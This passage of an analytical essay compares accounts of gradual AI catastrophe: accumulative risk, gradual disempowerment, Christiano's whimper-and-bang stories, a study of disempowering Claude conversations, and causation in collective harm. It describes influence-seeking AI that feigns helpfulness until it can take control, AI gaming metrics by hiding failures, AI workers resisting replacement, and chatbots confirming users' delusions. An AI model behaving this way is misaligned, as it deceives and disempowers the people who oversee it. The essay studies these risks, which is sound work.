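Research on global "polycrises", in which crises in several systems feed one another, provides terms that suit Kasirzadeh's account. A stress is a slow process that weakens a system, such as growing inequality or a warming climate. A trigger is a fast event that pushes the weakened system out of balance. The crisis is the harmful instability that follows. In the basic model, a crisis requires both a stress and a trigger, and the trigger multiplies the effect of the stress.

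The financial crisis of 2008 is the standard illustration. The stresses included a worldwide trade in opaque securities backed by overvalued houses, which had made the banks that held them dependent on one another. The trigger was the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September, and most people date the acute phase of the crisis from then. But the Federal Reserve had helped to rescue another investment bank, Bear Stearns, six months earlier, and the stresses remained after that rescue.

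A trigger can also be the last increment of the stress, such as the final fraction of a degree of warming that tips part of the climate, in which case it is hardly a separate event. Or stress in one system can produce the trigger in another, as when damage to habitats brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals and a virus crosses over. The attack on the grids in the 2040 scenario seems to be of this second kind, because years of poor digital security lead to the attack that cuts off the electricity supply. Polycrisis researchers dislike the phrase "perfect storm" because it suggests that the causes coincide by bad luck. Kasirzadeh uses the phrase, but the causes in her scenario coincide because they reinforce one another.

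In this model, a crisis ends when the system settles into either its old condition or a new one. The new condition may be stable and terrible, as slavery was for long periods. Whether a crisis is an existential catastrophe depends more on the condition that follows than on the crisis itself. If the wars of the 2040s ended after ten years and the survivors rebuilt, the crisis would have been appalling and had a clear starting date, but humanity would have kept its potential.

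### Recovery, complexity and the missing thresholds

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that a social collapse should not count as an existential catastrophe, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere, and in the 2040 scenario a collapse spreads in a similar way.

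The reply explains why a collapse might be global, but the objection was about whether it would be permanent. Covid-19 is an awkward example because it spread everywhere and societies then largely recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the steps that lead from an AI failure to an existential outcome, including that the damage spreads, that attempts to stop it fail, and that recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own argument. Interconnection supports the claim that damage would spread, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that recovery would fail, because people live in many different places and circumstances, and some could probably adapt.

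She could have made a better reply by pointing out that survivors of earlier collapses could trade with and learn from civilisations elsewhere, while a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside it to help. Recovery is also harder than collapse in the simple model. At r = −0.38, a push of 0.11 topples the good state, and restoring it takes a push of 1.68. But that makes recovery hard, not impossible, and the equation assumes a stable bad state, so it can't be evidence that a real society has one. A collapse that cut off the electricity would also switch off many of the AI systems that had been causing the stress, which might make recovery easier. The hypothesis still needs an argument that the collapse would be unrecoverable.

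The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to use, because nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is "a key advantage" because it reflects the world's interdependence, so the model can guide monitoring of critical thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. She also calls for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

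This works as a defence of taking the risk seriously. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why harms from everyday use of AI are easy to miss. Often no single event draws attention to them. They are also hard to attribute. If someone becomes lonelier while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. It is also hard to decide what to measure and for how long. Li and colleagues rightly say that these difficulties are not evidence that the harms are absent. Most of the harms they discuss, such as flattery and loss of privacy, fall far short of the end of civilisation, though the paper accepts that accumulated effects could contribute to a later catastrophe.

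The reply is weaker as a defence of the model's usefulness, because it describes monitoring that doesn't yet exist. Tipping research does offer one general warning sign, which is that systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In the simple model, recovery is about ten times slower at r = −0.38 than at r = 0. Detecting this takes a long and reliable record of the system's state, and Hastings and colleagues say such records are often missing even for ecosystems. For a whole society, people would first have to agree on what to record. The sign is also little help in predicting when the next big shock will come. Kasirzadeh herself lists identifying early warning signals among the open questions.

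She also leaves open where the critical thresholds are. She suggests that people could set them by combining risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but she puts the task outside the scope of her paper. That is reasonable in a paper that introduces a hypothesis, but it leaves little except the final shock by which to date a catastrophe. It is also unclear which threshold matters. It could be the level of stress at which the good state disappears, or the lower level at which an ordinary shock is enough to push society out of it. In the example where r falls by 0.01 a year, the good state disappears about 38.5 years after the start. Ordinary shocks become large enough a little before year 37 if their size is 0.2, and in about year 28 if it is 0.5. Two people who agreed about everything that had happened to this society could therefore disagree by nine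 years about when it became fragile, only because they expected different shocks.

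## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a final shock

The forty-year decline needs no final shock, large or small. Nothing collapses, and ministries, firms and courts may run more smoothly at the end than at the start. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something like this is a serious possibility. They think people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

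### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for societies as well as for machines. They call an economy or a government aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

1. The large systems people live in, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
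3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a loss of alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

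The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocides, but even the worst of them needed people to grow food, drive trains and carry guns. People therefore kept some influence, and regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did this work instead, a regime might last without its people's cooperation.

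The first claim can sound too generous, since many governments serve only a few of their citizens. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the related objection that the framework depends on enough alignment now to keep corrective feedback working, so a wrong estimate of present alignment would undermine the rest of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues had already said that they don't claim existing systems satisfy everyone, and they take no position on whether those systems are just. Their argument requires only some present alignment that AI could remove. The objection is stronger against their proposed remedies, because people who already have little influence over their government have fewer ways to protect what they have left.

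### Control over the economy, culture and the state

| | Explicit control | Implicit control | How AI could weaken both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work, and less of the income reaches workers |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out | AI creates ideas and passes them on |
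| State | Elections, public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse | AI supplies the revenue and does the officials' and soldiers' work |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what it produces, so the economy serves them reasonably well even when nobody is steering it. A town gets a bakery because its residents want bread and earn enough to pay for it. If AI did the work, the residents would still want bread but might have less money to buy it. Firms would have more reason to serve whoever had money, which could include other firms run by AI.

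Kulveit and colleagues explain that earlier machines didn't have this effect because they took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI may be able to do those too. If people keep enough work that AI can't do better or more cheaply, the argument is much weaker.

Wages may not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before AI can do every task. Human skills might start to decline before AI can replace them. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which will give firms another reason to use AI.

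In culture, harmful ideas are implicitly limited by their need for living believers. An ideology that destroyed every community that adopted it would not last long, but AI could keep it going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of machines helping to spread a cultural pattern. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

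Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, as Arkhipov did in 1962. A government with an automated army would no longer need to worry about refusals or about mutiny by soldiers whose families it had mistreated. AI surveillance could also help it predict protests and stop them early.

### From wages to votes

The link between taxes and political influence shows how a loss in one system can spread to another. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. A general strike would quickly cost it a lot of money, so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. They also have a financial reason to fund schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax.

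AI then takes over most jobs, and the share of government revenue that depends on wages falls to 15%. Most of the rest comes from the profits of a few AI companies. A strike now costs the government little, and the government no longer recovers what it spends on schools. The companies can threaten to move abroad, so ministers listen to them and relax the rules on automation. More jobs disappear, the share of revenue that depends on wages falls again, and citizens have even less bargaining power.

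Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing the companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would come to depend on the government for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes. The payments might be generous for decades, but people would have less power to insist on them.

"Rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, provide some evidence for the link. Political scientists have long argued that their governments answer less to citizens because they collect little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway shows that oil money needn't end democracy, but it was already a working democracy when it found oil, and its citizens still do most of the country's work. Even a rentier state needs people in its army and police, so full automation would be a stronger test of the theory than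 oil has been.

Retired people in rich democracies are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments treat them fairly well, partly because they vote. This suggests that explicit control, such as voting, can work without much economic leverage. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials count their votes. Nobody knows whether voting would protect a whole population that did little paid work.

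Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that one system would keep the others in check. One system's influence on another can help people or harm them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies likewise have a reason to oppose some regulation now, even if they have no plan to disempower anyone. A government that restricted harmful AI-made culture might protect its citizens, but it would also gain more power over what they see and believe.

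### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People who are relatively disempowered may keep their wealth, or become much richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and can reach more people than in the past, but the cultures have relatively little influence within the states around them. A relatively disempowered humanity might have low crime, efficient public services and a booming economy, but eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to people.

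In absolute disempowerment, people also lose the ability to meet their needs or protect their basic freedoms. AI-run firms might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable in an apparently rich economy, though entertainment might stay cheap. Laws might become too complex to follow without AI, and governments might treat human decision-making as a source of error and eliminate it.

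Kulveit and colleagues count even the relative version as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends of its own choosing. This loss meets Ord's definition if it is permanent. *80,000 Hours' Gradual disempowerment*, written for people choosing careers, leaves more room for doubt. Some versions might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems managing society for happy people, and humanity might one day willingly hand over the future. The greater worry is a transfer that few people intended or would endorse. People could therefore agree on every fact about a disempowered society and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

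Absolute disempowerment would also be easier to recognize than relative disempowerment. People would notice hunger or the loss of their freedoms, and historians could date the change to at least the right decade. In relative disempowerment, the harm is the loss of influence itself, which people could suffer during the most prosperous years of their lives.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) tells two connected stories about how people might lose control, one slowly and one suddenly, if they fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend. He calls the slow ending a whimper and the sudden one a bang.

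In the first story, AI makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure, but helps less with what they actually want. For example, a police force wants less crime but measures reported crime. At first, both fall. Later, AI improves the figures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People notice and choose better measures, until society becomes too complex for them to do this without AI. Reform movements appear but aim at the wrong things, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Aird cites this world as one with perhaps no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

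In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence, and they score well because doing well in training helps them gain it. They behave helpfully while they depend on people. Eventually, society can no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is especially vulnerable. A few systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and people permanently lose control. This story has a trigger, much like Kasirzadeh's, but the systems that remain are also trying to keep their influence.

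Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction. One day, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated institutions. The ignored order has an exact date, but the leaders may have lost control months before they discovered it that day.

In the comments on his essay, Christiano accepts that the period in which people can no longer steer society might be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later. He focuses on the earlier period because people could still have done something then. He also thinks it is common sense to blame the time when everything got out of control, even if there were no robot armies yet.

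Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same discussion, doubts that society would stay only partly in control through a forty-year decline. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo much of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose almost everything well before forty years had passed.

Gradual disempowerment differs from both of Christiano's stories, though some readers treat it as a retelling of them. Kulveit (2025) objects to that reading in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, and he is right about the second story, because his own argument needs no influence-seeking AI. The first story is closer, but it depends on AI pursuing measures that differ from what people want. In gradual disempowerment, every system could do exactly what its owner asked. Competing firms could each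 ask for lower costs and get them, until people as a whole had lost influence that none of the firms had meant to take.

### A collapse or a society that works

Kasirzadeh's account and the gradual disempowerment account both begin with many small changes and no hostile superintelligence, and Kulveit and colleagues cite her hypothesis as related work. But she describes a society that loses resilience, while they describe one in which people lose influence, which can happen even if the society stays resilient. For example, an automated economy might withstand pandemics and strikes better than the present one does, and might also withstand its citizens' attempts to change it.

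Kasirzadeh's accumulative account requires a triggering event and an unrecoverable collapse. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a catastrophe that requires neither, although a collapse could still happen along the way. Someone looking for a final shock in a prosperous but disempowered society would find none, and might conclude that there had been no catastrophe.

The two accounts are easy to mix up, as Chin (2025) does in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, but bases the step-by-step model on Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario. In that model, AI displaces human labour, people can't find work that pays, and they lose their autonomy and can no longer afford to live. The model's "event" is the displacement of labour, which could take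 decades, and no critical event follows it.

Chin's historical precedent is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell abruptly, briefly losing almost $1 trillion in value, and rebounded in less than half an hour. Investigators traced the fall to one large sell order and the selling by trading algorithms that followed. Automated trading had spread over years, so the crash is a fair example of a slow change that ends in a sudden failure. But it is a poor example of gradual disempowerment, because it had a trigger and the market recovered almost at once.

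### Whether people could take control back

The loss of human influence counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call it "effectively irreversible", and several things could make it so. To recover their influence, people would need the bargaining power they had lost. A country that put people back in charge of its firms and ministries might fall behind its rivals. People might also have forgotten how to do the work.

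In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them. If AI workers count as people, almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then oppose going back.

These reasons need not all apply at once. The opposition of AI workers, for example, matters only once they can act on it, and only if they would resist. 80,000 Hours lists a further reason for optimism: advanced AI might help people solve the problem if they avoid the other dangers. If a government still wanted to know how much influence its citizens had lost, an AI assistant that told it honestly would be useful.

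*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to estimate when the loss of human capacity would become irreversible. In its model, governments keep moving money and experts from long-term planning to visible crises, become less able to judge for themselves, and delegate more to AI. The loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with some safeguards, including ways to contest AI decisions. These figures depend on how strongly each process in the simulation is assumed to reinforce the others, which is hard to measure in a real government. The simulation is more useful for showing how a safeguard can delay a loss without preventing it than for predicting when the loss would occur.

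The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example from the writer Beren Millidge that Kulveit and colleagues mention. The aristocracy never recovered its former dominance, and it would be hard to name the year its decline became inevitable. So owning most of a country's wealth doesn't guarantee lasting influence. This is only a partial precedent for gradual disempowerment by AI, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, who had reasons to keep society fit for humans.

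Most estimates of the likelihood of gradual disempowerment are personal judgments. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He thought the loss of control was most likely to happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Even on that short timetable, extinction comes about a decade after the loss of control.

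### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues take enough account of how people would respond. In his view, their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as protest, regulation and organised conflict. As a result, he argues, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition.

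People have often fought technology that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks the highly skilled workers who now face displacement may organise better than the Luddites did. He also expects opposing blocs to form between people whose jobs depend on AI companies and people who have lost out.

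Expectations alone might change the outcome. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks a belief that AI is about to transform everything could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. This upheaval might lead people to stop or redirect AI development, which would prevent the transformation they expected.

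Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they argue that resistance would probably fail. Companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Countries that gave up some of the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence might end up with weaker economies than countries that didn't. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence it too. Jedlička's criticism that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance is therefore not quite right. He has a stronger case when he says that they describe open conflict only briefly and assume that an AI-equipped security force would keep a revolution under control.

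The historical examples support both sides. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. Workers did win votes, unions and safer factories over the following century, but employers and governments needed their labour and military service throughout. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because the studios still needed scripts from them. If AI removes that need, the history of successful resistance is a poor guide to what happens afterwards, though a much better one to what people could achieve beforehand. A lot therefore depends on whether people see the danger while their work is still needed.

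Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would push them all toward disempowerment. However, a country that protected its people's influence would only need to defend itself and support itself economically, and a somewhat poorer country with nuclear weapons might manage that for a long time.

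Jedlička allows that the future might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until unrest or revolution interrupts it. If he is right, a gradual process could still end with a sudden event. An uprising might restore people's influence, in which case no existential catastrophe would have occurred up to that point. Or the authorities might suppress it and leave people without influence for decades or permanently.

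Suppose that in year 28 of the forty-year decline a general strike fails because AI keeps the power stations running and drones clear the streets. The strike fails this way because the country had stopped needing the strikers over the previous ten or fifteen years. The same strike in year 10 might have brought down the government. Even so, historians might well date the loss of human control to the week of the failed strike.

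### Evidence from conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct large-scale evidence on how AI use affects people's control over their own decisions. The four researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic.

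The study looked for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. No researcher read users' conversations without permission.

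Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. These cases made up 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

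In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. In another 0.018%, there were signs that users had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, but the researchers could not tell why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

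Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average, as well as those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This fits the idea that people could welcome a loss of control or fail to notice it. But users gave lower ratings than average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. As Jedlička would expect, people do object to some losses once they recognise them.

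Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations with one company's chatbot and defined disempowerment by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and their choices are their own, so their results don't measure people's influence over society. Someone could use Claude to write a truthful letter that fully expressed their values and send it to a ministry that no longer paid attention to letters. Sharma and colleagues would count that person as empowered, but Kulveit and colleagues would not. The reverse is also possible, since a person who lets a chatbot write all their love letters may still have a vote that counts and a job that an employer needs a human to do.

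The researchers suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve whatever the AI produces, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still appeared to be doing it. This is plausible, but testing it would require following workplaces and governments over several years.

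Labour's share of economic output is more relevant to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable in the United States, at around 60%, so the loss of influence they fear had not yet appeared in that measure when they wrote. A lasting fall would support their third claim, but it would not prove that people had lost control, because they might still be able to elect a government that taxed the profits and did as they asked.

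## Redundant causes and many actors: when no one act makes the difference

If ten thousand firms replace their staff with AI and people lose their influence over the economy, the managers of each firm can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. The firms still caused it together. Anyone looking for the cause therefore needs a test that doesn't rule out every firm just because the others would have been enough.

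The usual legal test for causation is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. It works well when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. It fails when causes are redundant, which philosophers call overdetermination. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. Since the forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, neither caused the fire according to the but-for test. Partly because of cases like this, Australia's High Court decided in 1991 that the but-for test could not be the only test of causation.

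### Two ways to repair the test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Under his test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The match, the dry wood and the oxygen were enough to burn the forest, but the wood and the oxygen alone were not, so the match is a cause. The lightning is also a cause, because it was a necessary part of a similar set with the wood and the oxygen.

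Halpern and his fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl use equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Let M be 1 if the arsonist drops the match, L be 1 if lightning strikes, and F be 1 if the forest burns. Then

F = max(L, M)

In the but-for test, we change only M to 0. F is still 1, so the match doesn't count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl let us change other variables as well. If we also set L to 0, the fire does depend on the match, so the match is a cause under their definition.

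The Halpern–Pearl definition limits which hypothetical changes we can consider, so that irrelevant events don't become causes. These limits matter when one cause acts before another can. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it obviously broke the bottle. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts her throw as a cause because the bottle's shattering would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw is not a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle and the definition doesn't let us ignore that fact.

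If one AI company's system seizes control two weeks before a rival's would have, the first company caused the seizure, even though stopping its system would have delayed a seizure by only two weeks.

Halpern prefers equations because verbal tests leave room for argument about what "sufficient" means. But his definition identifies causes only within a given model, and someone has to supply that model's equations. He regards this as an advantage, since people can then argue about which model describes the world better. For a loss of human influence, that argument would take a long time to settle, because there are no agreed equations for how a firm's hiring affects a citizen's power over the government. Two investigators could therefore use the same definition and name different causes.

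Both repairs also treat decisive and redundant causes alike. If a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none, all eleven voters are causes of the victory, just as the six winning voters are in a six–five result. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of responsibility, which for any cause is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In the six–five election k is 0, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the eleven–nil election, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

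### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each deploy a powerful AI system in the same week, and any six of these systems are enough to make people lose control permanently. If any one developer had held back, the other nine systems would still have been enough, so none of the deployments passes the but-for test.

All ten developers pass Wright's test, because any one developer's deployment and five others are together enough for the loss of control, while those five alone are not. The degree of responsibility depends on how many other developers would have to hold back before one developer's deployment became decisive. This takes four of the other nine, leaving five. So k is 4, and each developer's degree of responsibility is 1/5.

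These degrees measure how close each act came to being decisive. If only seven developers had deployed, each would have had a degree of 1/2, and if only six had, each would have had a degree of 1. The degrees are not shares of the blame, since ten fifths add up to two, not one.

Now suppose the developers deploy one system a year. The sixth deployment crosses the threshold in year 6, and people lose control. This deployment is a trigger with an exact date. If that developer had not deployed its system, the next developer's system would have crossed the threshold in year 7, so preventing the trigger would have delayed the loss of control by one year.

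A year could be very valuable if governments were about to agree on a limit. Otherwise, if the remaining developers kept to their plans, five of the ten would have had to abstain to prevent the loss altogether.

The but-for test's answer here depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. The loss of control in year 6 depends equally on each of the first six deployments, and the sixth differs only in having come after the other five. If the developer in year 2 had abstained, for example, there would have been only five systems in year 6. If the outcome is instead that people lost control at some time in the ten years, it depends on no single deployment. Each of the first six developers still has a degree of responsibility of 1/5 for it, and the last four have none because, like Billy's rock, their systems arrived too late.

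With redundant causes, therefore, the loss of control still happens on a particular date, but the deployment that triggers it can be unimportant. How much that deployment matters depends on whether another developer would have deployed anyway, and how soon. If only six developers had ever wanted to deploy, stopping the sixth would have kept people in control for good. An investigator who knew everything about the sixth deployment but nothing about the other developers' plans could not tell whether stopping it would have prevented the loss or delayed it by a year.

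Halpern calls the formula for responsibility "admittedly a naive definition". He mentions that it could instead halve responsibility with each further change, which would give the ten developers 1/16 each. The formula ignores how many ways there are to make an act decisive. Suppose that a large company runs three systems, two small companies run two each, and any three systems are enough for a loss of control. The large company could prevent the loss by withdrawing together with either small one, but the two small companies could not prevent it together, because the large company's three systems would remain. Each company needs one other to withdraw before its own decision matters, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although the large company has two possible partners and each small company has only one.

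*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among the members of a group. If the three companies withdraw one at a time, there are six possible orders. The large company's withdrawal prevents the loss in four of them, and each small company's does so in one. The large company therefore gets 2/3 of the responsibility and each small one gets 1/6. This seems closer to what a regulator would want to know, though it's still true that no company could prevent the loss alone.

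### Whether some act must trigger the harm

The ten-developer example assumes a sharp threshold, but a real loss of influence might not have one. Philosophers have debated this possibility using Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers. In Julia Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. The last setting is excruciating, but the victim can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each torturer claims to have made no difference.

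Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that acts cannot together cause pain if none of them makes a difference to how the victim feels. Suppose each act turns up a dial connected to a victim, who is asked at every setting whether they are in pain. The victim answers no at the bottom of the dial and yes at the top. If each setting felt the same as the one before it, the answer could never change, so at least one turn of the dial must make a difference to how the victim feels. That difference might be tiny, such as reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Kagan concludes that whenever people cause harm together in this way, some act, or some number of acts, triggers it.

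Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no such act. One of Kagan's examples is a village whose people overfish their lake until the fish can no longer replace themselves. Kagan thinks catching one fish too many triggers the crash, but Nefsky thinks there might be "no precise triggering point" between a population that can recover and one that can't.

She also doubts that a change in the victim's answers would show which act was responsible. Suppose a meter displays only whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Close to one kilovolt, small disturbances in the mechanism could make the display change at any moment, so the increase just before the change probably didn't cause it.

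The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses both examples in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks a fish population's health gets worse by degrees, and only the label "healthy" is vague. He accepts that the latest increase in the meter's voltage may not have mattered. But given the mechanism's exact state at that moment, there was some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, and one of the earlier increases must have reached it.

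This shows that there is a threshold, but a threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone's act made a difference. Suppose the display changes after 990 increases and there have been 1,000. If any one of them, including the 990th, had not happened, there would still have been 999, which is enough to change the display.

Kagan makes the same point with the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If customers buy exactly 50 in a day, each of them makes a difference, because with 49 sales the butcher would have ordered one crate instead of two. If they buy 67, none of them does. Even the customer who buys the fiftieth chicken and prompts the second order changes nothing, because the next customer would have prompted it instead. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total sold, not on the customer's place in the queue. So even if Kagan is right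 that every collective harm has a threshold, there may be particular harms where no single act made the difference.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends part of Kagan's view. He argues that if each setting on the dial were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since the last is more painful, some step must make a difference, although it may be indeterminate which one. But Hedden denies that every collective harm has a threshold, because two outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. For example, a career in music and a career in law might be on a par. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the law career better, but many people would still find neither better. When outcomes are on a par, each step can lead to an outcome no worse than the one before,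 even though the last is clearly worse than the first.

This could easily be true of relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer as their influence shrinks. Suppose they lose a little influence and gain a little comfort every year. Perhaps no year leaves them worse off than the one before, yet after forty years they are much worse off. In that case no decision made things worse, and there was no trigger for even complete records to reveal.

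Kagan's argument is stronger if the question is whether people can still do some particular thing. A general strike could force the government to change course in year 1 but not in year 40. If someone had asked every week whether a strike could still do this, the answer would have had to change at some point, even if only from "certainly" to "almost certainly". An investigator might then find a step that changed something, though it would probably be one of many small steps that did.

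The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr concludes in *Making a vague difference* (2024) that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that Kagan's conclusion is wrong. That seems fair. The dispute matters here because it concerns whether a slow AI catastrophe must have a trigger. If Kagan is right, humans lose control at some particular level of automation and one firm was the one to reach it, though perhaps nobody could ever know which, whereas on Nefsky's view there might be no such firm. In either case, one firm's decision would not be a good explanation of the loss of control.

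### What one firm's restraint could achieve

Kagan wanted to show that people can have a reason not to do something even if doing it would probably make no difference. In his example, a customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher will sell has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, which averages one extra chicken per purchase.

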